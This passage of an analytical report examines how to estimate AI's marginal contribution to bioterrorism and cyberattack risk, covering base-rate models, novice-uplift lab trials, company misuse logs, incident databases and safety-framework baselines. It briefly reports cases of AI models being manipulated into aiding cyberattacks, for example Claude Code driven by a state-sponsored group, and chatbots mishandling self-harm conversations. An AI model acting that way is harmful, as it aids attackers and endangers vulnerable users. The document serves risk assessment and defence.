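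All three rely on public sources, so they omit plots known only to intelligence agencies. They also do not cover secret state weapons programmes.

The base rate depends heavily on which entries an assessor counts. The 33 attacks average about 0.7 a year and Carus's 21 uses average 0.2, but his confirmed cases for the 1990s, most of them hoaxes, average 15. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* found published estimates between 0.35 and 3.5 a year. None of these is the rate of deliberate epidemics, and no obvious factor would convert any of them into that rate.

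### Cases that surface late or never

In 1984 a religious cult in Oregon, the Rajneeshees, made an estimated 751 people ill by contaminating salad bars. According to Carus, the first official account of the attack came out in 1997. He also notes that nearly all terrorists who use a biological agent try to keep it secret, often because their plan depends on nobody suspecting a deliberate outbreak. Some attacks may therefore have been mistaken for natural outbreaks.

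New cases can also reverse a trend. When Carus began, only three of his 12 terrorist cases dated from the 1990s. By his 2001 revision, 19 of 27 did, and he wrote of growing interest in biological agents. In START's data, 1998 stands out because the Chinese government reported 22 events by a single group that year. Chinese authorities reported only two other events from 1990 to 2024.

Attempts are harder to count than attacks. For example, Righetti finds about eight public incidents involving ricin, a plant toxin, in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it, over 30 times the public figure. They may be wrong, but the public record isn't complete enough to show it, because state and local authorities have no general duty to report plots they stop.

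Survivorship bias could greatly distort the success rates. START's database contained 48 attempts by individuals to obtain biological agents when Righetti used it, and ten (21%) had succeeded. The true rate would be 10% if another 48 people had tried and failed unnoticed, or 34% if another ten had succeeded unnoticed. Righetti thinks the database is more likely to be missing failures than successes. He also cites a finding that lone terrorists were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparations, in a sample that necessarily excludes anyone the police never caught.

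### Righetti's six parameters

Righetti's scenario covers an individual or a group of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, who make and release a virus that kills more than 10,000 people. He multiplies six quantities:

people with the means × success in the laboratory × success outside it × share who try each year × chance of an epidemic × deaths.

He estimates the first four separately for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else:

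| Parameter | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | US education and wealth statistics, scaled up to the world |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | Expert opinion and surveys |
| Could also overcome the practical obstacles outside one | 67% | 26% | 26% | Other kinds of plots and crimes, adjusted by judgement |
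| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million | A few cases, other kinds of violence, judgement |
| Release causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Private discussions with experts |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Natural epidemics |

(Righetti labels the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but he uses the numbers as success rates. His summary also gives 33% where his detailed tables have 26%.)

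The first and last rows have the most data, but the average death toll still depends on how much weight he gives to a few enormous epidemics. Worm damage has the same heavy-tailed pattern.

Righetti knew of no public study that had tested whether non-experts could succeed at the laboratory work. He relied on a survey whose answers spanned several orders of magnitude, and checked it against error rates in unrelated work. For example, an expert with a 3% chance of failing at each of 14 steps, as in some surgery, has a 65% chance of completing them all.

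The estimate in the third row can depend heavily on the reference class. Two of 32 known plots to kill a US president since the Second World War injured their target (6%), while 18 of 23 major heists succeeded (78%). Righetti treats these rates as outer limits and the 21% from START's database as a closer match. He then raises the 21%, because someone who has already managed the laboratory work is probably more capable than the average plotter.

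Bioterrorism cases matter most for the fourth row. Righetti judges that about two science graduates in 30 years might have tried to cause an epidemic if they could, or about 0.01 per million people a year. Assassination attempts on US presidents suggest a rate of about 0.1. He settles on 0.03 for science graduates and gives biology PhDs ten times that rate, arguing that they are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed. He cites Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher the FBI suspected of sending the 2001 letters. With these values, PhDs contribute about three-quarters of the baseline risk, so most of it depends on a judgement about the motives of 150,000 people, based on very few cases.

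As a rough check, applying the fourth row to everyone in the three groups, including those who would fail, gives about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide, or nearly 80 in 30 years. In START's database, Righetti found 13 instances of people pursuing biological agents of any kind between 1993 and 2024. The difference may arise because most attempts leave no public trace or because the rates are too high for people without training. It may also be that people who know they would fail seldom try, in which case the rates hold only for those who are capable.

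### From 0.15% to 1% a year

The AI scenario assumes that a randomised trial finds AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. It also assumes that AI helps such people write an attack plan that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. Righetti then raises the laboratory success rates for the three groups to 40%, 11% and 1%. He also doubles the share of science graduates and others who would try, since people may be more tempted by something they expect to work. He leaves the success rates outside the laboratory unchanged, reasoning that AI's help would roughly cancel out the lower average ability of the people who now get that far.

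He ran a simulation that drew values at random from a range for each parameter. Six subject experts and five superforecasters then reviewed a draft and gave their own estimates. The table shows medians, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
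| Deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

Righetti therefore estimates the marginal risk at about 0.9 percentage points, or 12,000 deaths a year, which he values at roughly $100 billion. That is enough to meet one AI company's definition of severe harm.

The agreement with the reviewers is weaker support than it looks. They had read his reasoning and numbers before giving their own, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them. Some reviewers disagreed so much that their 90% intervals didn't overlap.

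Only part of the rise comes from the result the trial would measure. Multiplying the point values gives a baseline of 0.16%. Raising only the success rate of science graduates, from 1% to 11%, brings the estimate to 0.47%. The remaining rise to 1% comes from assuming that AI also helps PhDs and people without degrees, and that more people try. Those assumptions are plausible, but a trial on science graduates would not test them.

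### Why the point values don't reproduce the medians

The same multiplication gives 1.1% for the AI scenario, close to the simulated median. For deaths, it gives about 4,100 and 28,000 a year, twice what Righetti reports. This discrepancy isn't necessarily a mistake, because multiplying medians doesn't generally give the median of the product.

One source of the difference is that the median of a total can differ from the sum of the medians. Suppose two groups each independently contribute 1 unit of risk with probability two-thirds and 10 units with probability one-third. Each group's median is 1, but the probability that both contribute 1 is only four-ninths, so the median of the total is 11, not 2.

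For deaths, multiplying gives a higher answer than the simulation's median, probably mainly because 2.5 million is a mean. Righetti's range is 100,000 to 10 million. If the distribution is log-normal (symmetrical on a logarithmic scale), its median is 1 million and its mean is about 2.7 million.

Expected harm is a mean, but the 2,000 and 14,000 that Righetti calls "expected deaths" are medians of the simulated values. If those values are roughly log-normal, the width of the intervals implies means about four times as high, around 8,000 and 58,000. The marginal risk would then be about 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000, without changing any of his assumptions.

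### What fifty years without an epidemic can show

If the chance of an event is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of seeing none in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a quiet run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Fifty years without a deliberate epidemic gives an upper bound of 3/50, or about 6%, on the annual probability of one.

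Murray and colleagues were right that the absence of biological attacks sets an upper bound on the risk, but the bound is loose for an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, and Righetti's whole baseline interval lies below it. The chance of 50 years without such an epidemic is 93% if the annual risk is 0.15%, and 61% if it is 1%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only 1.5 to 1, so someone who began with even odds between the two should now be about 60% confident in the lower one. It would take about 350 years without such an epidemic to favour it by 20 to 1.

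Waiting for an attack would be an equally slow way to find out that AI had raised the risk. If the rate rose to 1% a year and stayed there, it would take about 300 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack.

Even the 6% bound assumes that people would recognise every deliberate epidemic as deliberate. If they would recognise only half, the bound doubles to 12%. The bound also treats all 50 years as comparable, although laboratory methods have become simpler over that time. An assessor who counted only the last 20 years would get a bound of about 15%.

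An assessor can instead start from a prior, a probability distribution chosen before looking at the data, and update it on the 50 years without an event. A prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives an average estimate of 1.9% a year. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1.0%. Both are several times Righetti's baseline, and the difference between them comes entirely from the prior. With no events to count, the estimate depends mostly on the assessor's starting assumptions, whether they are expressed as a prior or as six parameters.

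### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger survey in 2025, which Righetti used for some of his parameters. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters took part. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a post about the survey, AI had already reached some of these capabilities, and experts' forecasts fell back close to the baseline when they assumed safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

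The 0.3% and Righetti's 0.15% describe different events, so their similarity could easily be a coincidence. In a follow-up survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues explain that "human-caused" includes accidents such as laboratory leaks. The question also covers states and large groups. These broader criteria should make the figure higher than Righetti's, but the threshold of 100,000 deaths, ten times his, should make it lower.

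In the follow-up, 77 people predicted the result of a laboratory trial and estimated the risk of an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median risk estimate was again 0.3%, but the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Three months later, 65 of them returned and learned that AI had helped less than most had expected. The median fell to 0.2%, though 30 of the 65 didn't change their estimate.

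Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to suppose that a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. The median forecast rose by 0.4 percentage points, to 0.7%. That rise is close to the 0.3 points that Righetti's model gives when only the success rate of science graduates changes. The forecast about doubled while Righetti's estimate rose sevenfold, but these ratios are misleading because the forecasters' baseline includes accidents and state programmes, which helping novices would hardly affect.

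### Trials with novices

The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the closest so far to the test in Righetti's threshold, and Righetti was one of its authors. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. All could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models of mid-2025 without their safety filters. Participants worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks.

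Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, a rough 95% interval for AI's effect runs from ten percentage points worse to seven better. Righetti's threshold requires a gain of ten points, which is outside that range. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not pass the threshold, although it didn't exactly match Righetti's test. Most participants were undergraduates, they had two months instead of three, and Righetti's test requires an influenza virus.

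The trial is less reassuring about smaller effects. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), and more of its members than of the other group reached each of 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

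The trial's group without AI also bears on the baseline. Forecasters in the 2025 survey gave science graduates a 0.8% chance of making an influenza virus after three months of effort, and Righetti's average for them is 1%. In the trial, 6.6% of participants without AI finished the core tasks in two months using only the internet. Those tasks were easier, and nobody had to find equipment or hide, so 6.6% is too high for Righetti's purpose. If it were correct, his baseline would double to about 0.34%, even without help from AI.

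In the computer-based tests in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. An assessor who entered that improvement into Righetti's model as if it were an improvement in laboratory success would have greatly overstated how much the same generation of AI helped people doing laboratory work.

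The gap may exist because novices lacked manual skill, which text can't easily supply, or because the AI gave them bad advice, which newer models could improve on. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis of the participants' chats by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, found that the models had often been wrong, for instance about which materials to order, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The 5.2% therefore describes an obsolete set of models, though better advice might not lead more novices to finish. The forecasters still expected only modest progress, with a median of 7% for an AI group in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

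### Whether the barriers will last

Some specialists think bioterrorism is rare because it is hard in ways that information doesn't fix. Righetti cites Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book on barriers to bioweapons, which emphasises skills that scientists learn through practice and troubleshooting. He also lists Peppin and colleagues (2024) among those who consider the danger from AI speculative. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, is a strong example for their view. It had money and trained scientists, yet it failed in ten attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin, according to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*. The trial also supports their view, since more than nine in ten novices failed even with a laboratory provided. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not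 lab experiments*, Hall describes a report that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it at the bench.

Others reply that the barrier is lower than it looks and is falling. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. Righetti notes that many of the case studies behind the barriers argument date from the 1980s and 1990s, before protocols became simpler and training videos became common. Aum's failures came in that period and involved bacteria and toxins, not a virus that spreads by itself.

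The barriers argument is good support for a low baseline but much weaker support for a low marginal risk, because a record that reflects the difficulty of attacks is weak evidence of what would happen if that difficulty went away. As with ransomware, the number of attempts and their success rate can't be separated using the record alone. One attempt a year with a 1% chance of success and ten a year with a 0.1% chance each both give about one success a century. If AI then adds ten percentage points to each attempt's chance, the first case leads to a success about every nine years and the second to about one a year. So if AI does reduce the difficulty, it adds more risk if attacks have been rare mainly because they are difficult than if they have been rare because hardly anyone wants to carry them out.

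## Catalogues of AI misuse and AI incidents, and a test against mandatory reports

Records of ransomware, worms and bioterrorism contain few failed attempts and little information about whether AI played a part. AI companies' records seem better in both respects, because a company can log what an attacker asks its chatbot even if no attack follows. Public databases of AI incidents also record AI's role directly, as the FBI's AI label does for fraud complaints.

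### How Google used 12,000 cases

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) analysed more than 12,000 real cases of attempted AI use in cyberattacks. The paper describes the data as activity on Google's Gemini models by known hacking groups, mostly state-linked, from more than 20 countries. A case is therefore closer to a request than to an attack. Attackers asked for research on published software flaws, more persuasive fraudulent emails and help finding sensitive documents in large archives.

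The team combined these cases with records of past breaches to decide which attacks to test AI models on. It favoured attack types that were common, did serious damage and looked likely to benefit from AI. It chose seven: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, two ways of injecting malicious code into websites, and attacks through previously unknown flaws.

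The team then looked for the costly steps, since AI saves an attacker little by making a cheap step free. Ten Google security experts estimated what it would cost a colleague of median skill to repeat 13 famous attacks without AI. On average, preparing the malware or exploit accounted for 36% of the cost, reconnaissance for 19%, and installing the malware for only 3%. If AI halved the cost of preparation, the whole attack would cost about 18% less.

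The 13 attacks were exceptionally damaging, so different steps may be costly in ordinary crime. A single case can also dominate the averages. The final phase, in which attackers steal or destroy what they came for, cost an average of $525,000 with the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign included and $16,500 without it.

A set of 12,000 real requests is much better than guesswork for choosing what to test, but it is a poor guide to future risk because attackers tend to ask a model for help it can give. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model the team tested, succeeded at only about 6% of the challenges that involved exploiting vulnerabilities. If attackers rarely asked for exploits at the time, the reason may only be that the models were bad at producing them. About a year later, Claude Mythos was producing working exploits for Firefox.

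As in SaferAI's models, selecting by prevalence tends to leave out attacks that nobody has tried yet. The team's other two criteria reduce this problem but don't remove it. Rodriguez and colleagues name threats from autonomous AI systems as a separate risk, yet all seven types on their list were familiar long before chatbots. SaferAI started from Google's collection, so a new type of attack could be left out at either stage, and if the two teams agree on which attacks matter, that is partly because they share a source.

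### What one company can see

Anthropic has published a similar analysis of its own users. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques with the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic concludes that attackers are using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. Verizon included some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), the median attacker among the 793 in that version sought help with about 15 techniques.

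Anthropic selected the 832 accounts from those it had banned because it had enough detail about what they did, which probably favours busy accounts. If it had also banned 3,000 accounts after one or two suspicious requests each, including them would cut the median from 15 techniques to one or two. The median of 15 therefore applies to well-documented attackers, who may be far from typical.

Mengesha and colleagues also summarise several companies' misuse reports. In 2024, OpenAI and Google mainly saw attackers using AI to save time on tasks such as phishing and debugging malware. In 2025, Google found the first malware that called a language model while running. That November, Anthropic described a state-sponsored group that had manipulated Claude Code, its programming agent, into carrying out a large-scale attack with little human help. This sequence probably reflects a real increase in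 misuse, but a company would also find more attackers if it gained users or improved its detection.

Verizon judged that AI was mostly automating and scaling up known techniques. CGTN (2026) reports that Verizon thought this assessment might already be out of date and that Verizon's data did not cover Mythos.

Each AI company mainly sees activity on its own services. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately sends no requests to its developer. For example, no AI company would have a log of the University of Toronto's worm prototype, because the worm ran on such models.

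This blind spot can make a safeguard look more effective than it is. Suppose 1,000 attackers use a company's chatbot and the company catches 20% of them, or 200. It then tightens its safeguards, and 400 attackers switch to downloadable models. At the same detection rate, the company now catches 120 of the remaining 600. Its reports show a 40% fall in misuse, although just as many attackers are using AI as before.

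Even a complete log would not measure uplift. It would show that someone asked for a command, but not whether they could have found it with a search engine or whether the attack worked.

### Which victims appear in threat reports

Security companies see attacks from the victim's side, so they can investigate an attack whichever model the attacker used. But they don't investigate or publicise every attack. *A tale of two cybers*, by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, covers 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security companies and 71 from independent research centres. Few of the commercial reports discussed attacks on civil society, and those that did concentrated on prominent victims.

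They attribute this to commercial incentives. Public reports advertise a company's paid services, which activists and small charities can't afford. A researcher at one company told them that an attack needed something unique, such as a new tactic, to appear in a public report. In 2018, for example, it was Citizen Lab, a university research group, that found spyware on the phone of the Saudi dissident Omar Abdulaziz.

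Some of the independent centres look specifically for attacks on civil society, so they are not a neutral benchmark, and the study is better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its size. Coverage may also have improved since. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2024) cites Microsoft figures in which non-governmental organisations and think tanks were the second most common targets of state-sponsored hackers in 2023.

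A preference for novelty could especially distort the record of AI misuse. The thousandth piece of malware to use a language model probably won't get its own report the way the first does, so published reports could become rarer as AI use becomes routine.

Changes in who contributes data can also create false trends. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms were succeeding more often. Verizon's count of breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. About 70% of the sector's breaches in both years were at firms of unknown size, and Verizon's contributors change from year to year, so the fall is probably noise. No source separated breaches that involved AI from the rest. The team declined to estimate a trend and labelled the question "unclassifiable".

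### How AI incident databases collect cases

The two best-known public catalogues of AI incidents both rely mainly on news reports, but they select them differently:

| | AI Incident Database | OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | A non-profit organisation | The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries |
| Source | Articles and documents that contributors submit | Clusters of stories from a news platform |
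| Selection | Human editors | Language models |
| Size in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses involving an AI system. The OECD defines "hazards" as events that could plausibly lead to harm. The AI Incident Database received 84% of its submissions from 123 named contributors, so its coverage depends heavily on what a small group of people reads. The OECD monitor processes stories in four-day windows, so an article that appears a week later may create a second entry for the same event.

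An incident can enter either database only if someone recognises that AI was involved, as with the FBI's AI label. This is easier with a self-driving car than with a successful fake. Both databases are also more likely to include dramatic events reported in English than slow or widely spread harm.

Mengesha and colleagues show how much an apparent increase in harm can depend on the database and the counting rules. They searched for cases in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm among American users. The OECD monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an almost tenfold increase. After the team removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, a threefold increase. The AI Incident Database had two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but two of the twelve described whole groups of users or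 chatbots. Counting everyone those two entries might cover raised the 2025 estimate to between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, at least 5,000 times the 2024 count.

The databases also influence the news they collect. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a blog post in which the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline saying that a study had found such fraud "on an industrial scale".

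### The comparison with California's collision reports

Abraham and colleagues, who include the founder of the AI Incident Database, tested the database against a more complete record. Companies that test autonomous vehicles on California's roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and their mileage every year. The team compared 793 of these collision reports with the 75 incidents the database listed under autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025. Even if all 75 were Californian collisions, the database would have captured about 9% of those reported to the state.

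The catalogue did not show when collisions rose and fell, although one with a low but steady reporting rate could. The team gives the period of overlap as 85 months from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing two months for news coverage to appear raised it to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

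The team then sorted each month in each record into one of six phases adapted from epidemic monitoring, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". A month with no incidents went into "no evidenced occurrence". Otherwise, the phase depended on how the month's count compared with that record's average and whether the count had been rising over three months. If the news-based record tracked the real situation, both records would usually be in the same phase.

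They were in the same phase in 15.3% of months. Two unrelated records would also agree sometimes, and from how often each one was in each phase, the team calculated that chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could exceed it:

κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

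Part of this poor result was unavoidable. The AI Incident Database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while California had at least one collision every month, so those 46 months could not match. Even perfect agreement in the other 39 months would have given a kappa of only 0.40. In those 39 months the phases matched 13 times, against about eight expected by chance, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.15, better than 0.062 but still weak.

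The two records could even move in opposite directions. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Over the following six months, the average level of incidents in the AI Incident Database rose slightly, which the team attributes to media coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but there was no drop in the database to match the fall in Cruise's collisions.

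Some of the disagreement also arises because the records cover different events. The database's 75 incidents include some from outside California and some with Teslas under human supervision. One involved the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, and another consisted of allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its software. A fairer test would take individual Californian collisions and check how many appear in the database.

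California's reports also have limits. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that companies differ in their routes, driving conditions and reporting practices. The warning is about the state's disengagement reports, which record when test cars leave autonomous mode and are also the source of the mileage data.

### What expert reading recovered

Abraham and colleagues next used their own knowledge of the industry to interpret the news reports. They set aside the Tesla cases and used the locations of the other incidents to work out when companies had begun or stopped driving in California. They identified Waymo's first Californian incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion by June 2022 and its withdrawal in October 2023.

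The team says this reading identified two of the most important breaks in the state's collision record. The nearest breaks its statistical method found were in December 2021 and August 2023, about six months and two months from the dates the reading gave. The team did the reading itself, in the same study that analysed the state's data, so this is weaker evidence than a blind test with an independent panel. As the team acknowledges, the reading dated changes in deployment, not changes in how dangerous each car was. Such dates are still useful because they can help an assessor avoid mistaking a fleet's departure for an improvement in safety.

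### The deepfake analysis

Abraham and colleagues had no benchmark for deepfakes, because nobody has to report them. They took 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and tried to adjust the monthly counts for use and publicity. They approximated use by counting the "stars" (a kind of bookmark) that programmers had given eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, with less weight on older stars. They approximated publicity by the number of Google searches for "deepfake". They then looked for lasting jumps in the gap between the actual count and the count predicted from these measures.

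The main jump came in March 2022, and the adjusted level averaged 0.43 standard deviations above normal over the next 43 months. The team found a lasting rise under every setting it tried, but in other versions of the analysis the jump came in September 2021, February 2022 or January 2023. The team links the jump to the release of particular face-swapping tools, but the date is too uncertain to support that link.

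The phase labels were even less stable. The six-phase scheme classified the period after March 2022 as "mitigated", but a simpler scheme that the team preferred for deepfakes classified it as "unmitigated". A policymaker checking whether existing measures were working would get opposite answers from the same data.

GitHub stars measure programmers' interest, not how many deepfakes people make. If deepfakes and the incidents they cause both grew tenfold while stars only doubled, the adjustment would show a fivefold rise in harm per deepfake that had not happened. The adjustment can also err in the other direction. Between February and September 2025, the database gained about 13 deepfake incidents a month, more than ever before, but the adjusted level was close to average because stars had increased too.

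The team also reports a statistically significant fall in risk after a TikTok policy in August 2020. It compared the three months before the policy with the three months after. The database was then gaining about one deepfake incident every three or four months, so one or two news stories could have produced the result.

### Counts without a measure of use

A rate is a count divided by the number of opportunities for the event to occur. Mengesha and colleagues calculated one for autonomous vehicles across the United States, using crash reports that companies must file with the federal road safety agency:

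| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 ÷ 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 | 1.9 |
| Estimated miles driven | 57 million | 187 million | 3.3 |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 | 0.58 |

Someone with only the first row would conclude that the cars had become more dangerous. The mileage for 2025 is uncertain because the team inferred it from Waymo's mileage and two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Those shares give a 2025 rate of between 4.4 and 7.5 crashes per million miles, below the 2024 rate in either case.

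Abraham and colleagues tried the same calculation with the AI Incident Database, dividing its incidents by test miles driven in California. The rate fell, but the trend was not statistically significant, and some of the incidents had happened in other states. Experience in aviation also suggests caution with voluntary reports. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), NASA says its voluntary aviation safety reports can't be used to estimate how often incidents occur or to establish a stable trend.

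To estimate marginal risk from even a reliable crash rate, an assessor also needs to know how many crashes human drivers would have caused over the same miles. A catalogue of AI incidents can't contain that number because every entry involves AI. If human drivers would have had three comparable crashes per million miles, autonomous vehicles added 366 crashes in 2024 and 460 in 2025, so their marginal harm grew while their crash rate fell. If the human rate were six, autonomous vehicles would have added 195 crashes in 2024 and prevented 101 in 2025.

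Nobody counts attempts at AI misuse, so there is no equivalent of miles driven, and new laws that require some developers to report serious incidents won't provide one. Mengesha and colleagues thought deepfake investment scams and the number of people exposed to them were both probably increasing. They couldn't tell which was growing faster, so they declined to say whether each attempted scam had become more or less likely to succeed.

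### What individual entries can support

A single well-documented case is enough to show that a type of harm exists. After Google found malware that used a language model as it ran, an assessor could no longer treat such malware as hypothetical. The case also shows roughly when the technique was in use and how it worked, which helps assessors design tests for new models.

With duplicates removed, a catalogue also gives a minimum number of harmful events, but that minimum may be too low to help much. Mengesha and colleagues estimated from OpenAI's figures that chatbots responded badly in about four million American conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2025. The OECD monitor contained three individual cases. The estimate of four million is very rough because it applies results from deliberately difficult test conversations to ordinary ones, but no plausible correction would bring it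 close to three.

Companies can use past incidents to anticipate problems with their own systems. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes a method from Trustible, which sells AI governance software. A language model summarises the intended purpose of the system behind each incident, and software compares it with the purpose of a system that a company plans to use. A company introducing a hiring tool could find past failures of other hiring tools, including those from different vendors. Kornilova and colleagues warn that finding no match is not evidence of safety, because the database favours events that attracted media or academic attention.

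The details of incidents can matter more than the number of them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of two accidents that involved the same autonomous vehicle and caused similar harm. Unexpected braking led to one, and a misidentified stop sign led to the other. The accidents would look identical in a count, but engineers would need to fix a different fault for each.

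## Company safety frameworks and the choice of a pre-AI or current-AI baseline

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which describe the severe risks they test for and the protections a dangerous model needs. Under many of these frameworks, a company assesses how much a model adds to existing risk, so it has to choose between a pre-AI baseline and a current-AI baseline, which includes the models attackers can already get.

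The choice can change the result tenfold. Suppose a country had 1,000 attacks in 2022. By 2026, better defences alone would have cut that to 700, but AI models released in the meantime keep it at 880, and a new model then raises it to 900:

| Baseline for 2026 | Calculation | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| The 2022 record | 900 − 1,000 | 100 fewer attacks |
| Pre-AI | 900 − 700 | 200 more |
| Current-AI | 900 − 880 | 20 more |

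AI as a whole adds 200 attacks in 2026, and the new model adds 20 of them. The 1,000 is the only baseline in the table that anyone could have counted, but using it as the baseline produces neither of these figures.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) reviewed developers' frameworks and found that they don't consistently specify which baseline they use. It recommends that developers name their baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Its example of a pre-AI baseline is a world with only 2023-level technology, which is not strictly pre-AI because it includes GPT-4. This probably matters little for weapons development but a good deal for phishing.

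### What the frameworks state

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets a 2023 baseline for its threshold on AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic asks whether a team would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists, and a footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This baseline removes newer models but keeps every other change since 2023, as a counterfactual baseline should. The threshold for known weapons, which covers AI that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, has no stated baseline year.

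For AI research, the same policy compares one period with another. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled, probably because AI had automated research. It would not consider the threshold crossed if progress stayed level only because AI was making up for a slowdown from other causes. AI's marginal effect would still be large in that case, just as a total of 1,000 attacks a year can include 200 that AI caused. Anthropic excludes this case because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and a level trend may simply continue. That is sensible for an early warning, but AI could be adding a lot to research without crossing the threshold.

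In the marginal risk section of its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reasons that a rival's release of a dangerous model without comparable safeguards could raise "the baseline risk of severe harm". The baseline for decisions about safeguards therefore depends on what other developers have released. OpenAI (2026) stated in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach, even though it had just published a separate document for new laws in California and the European Union.

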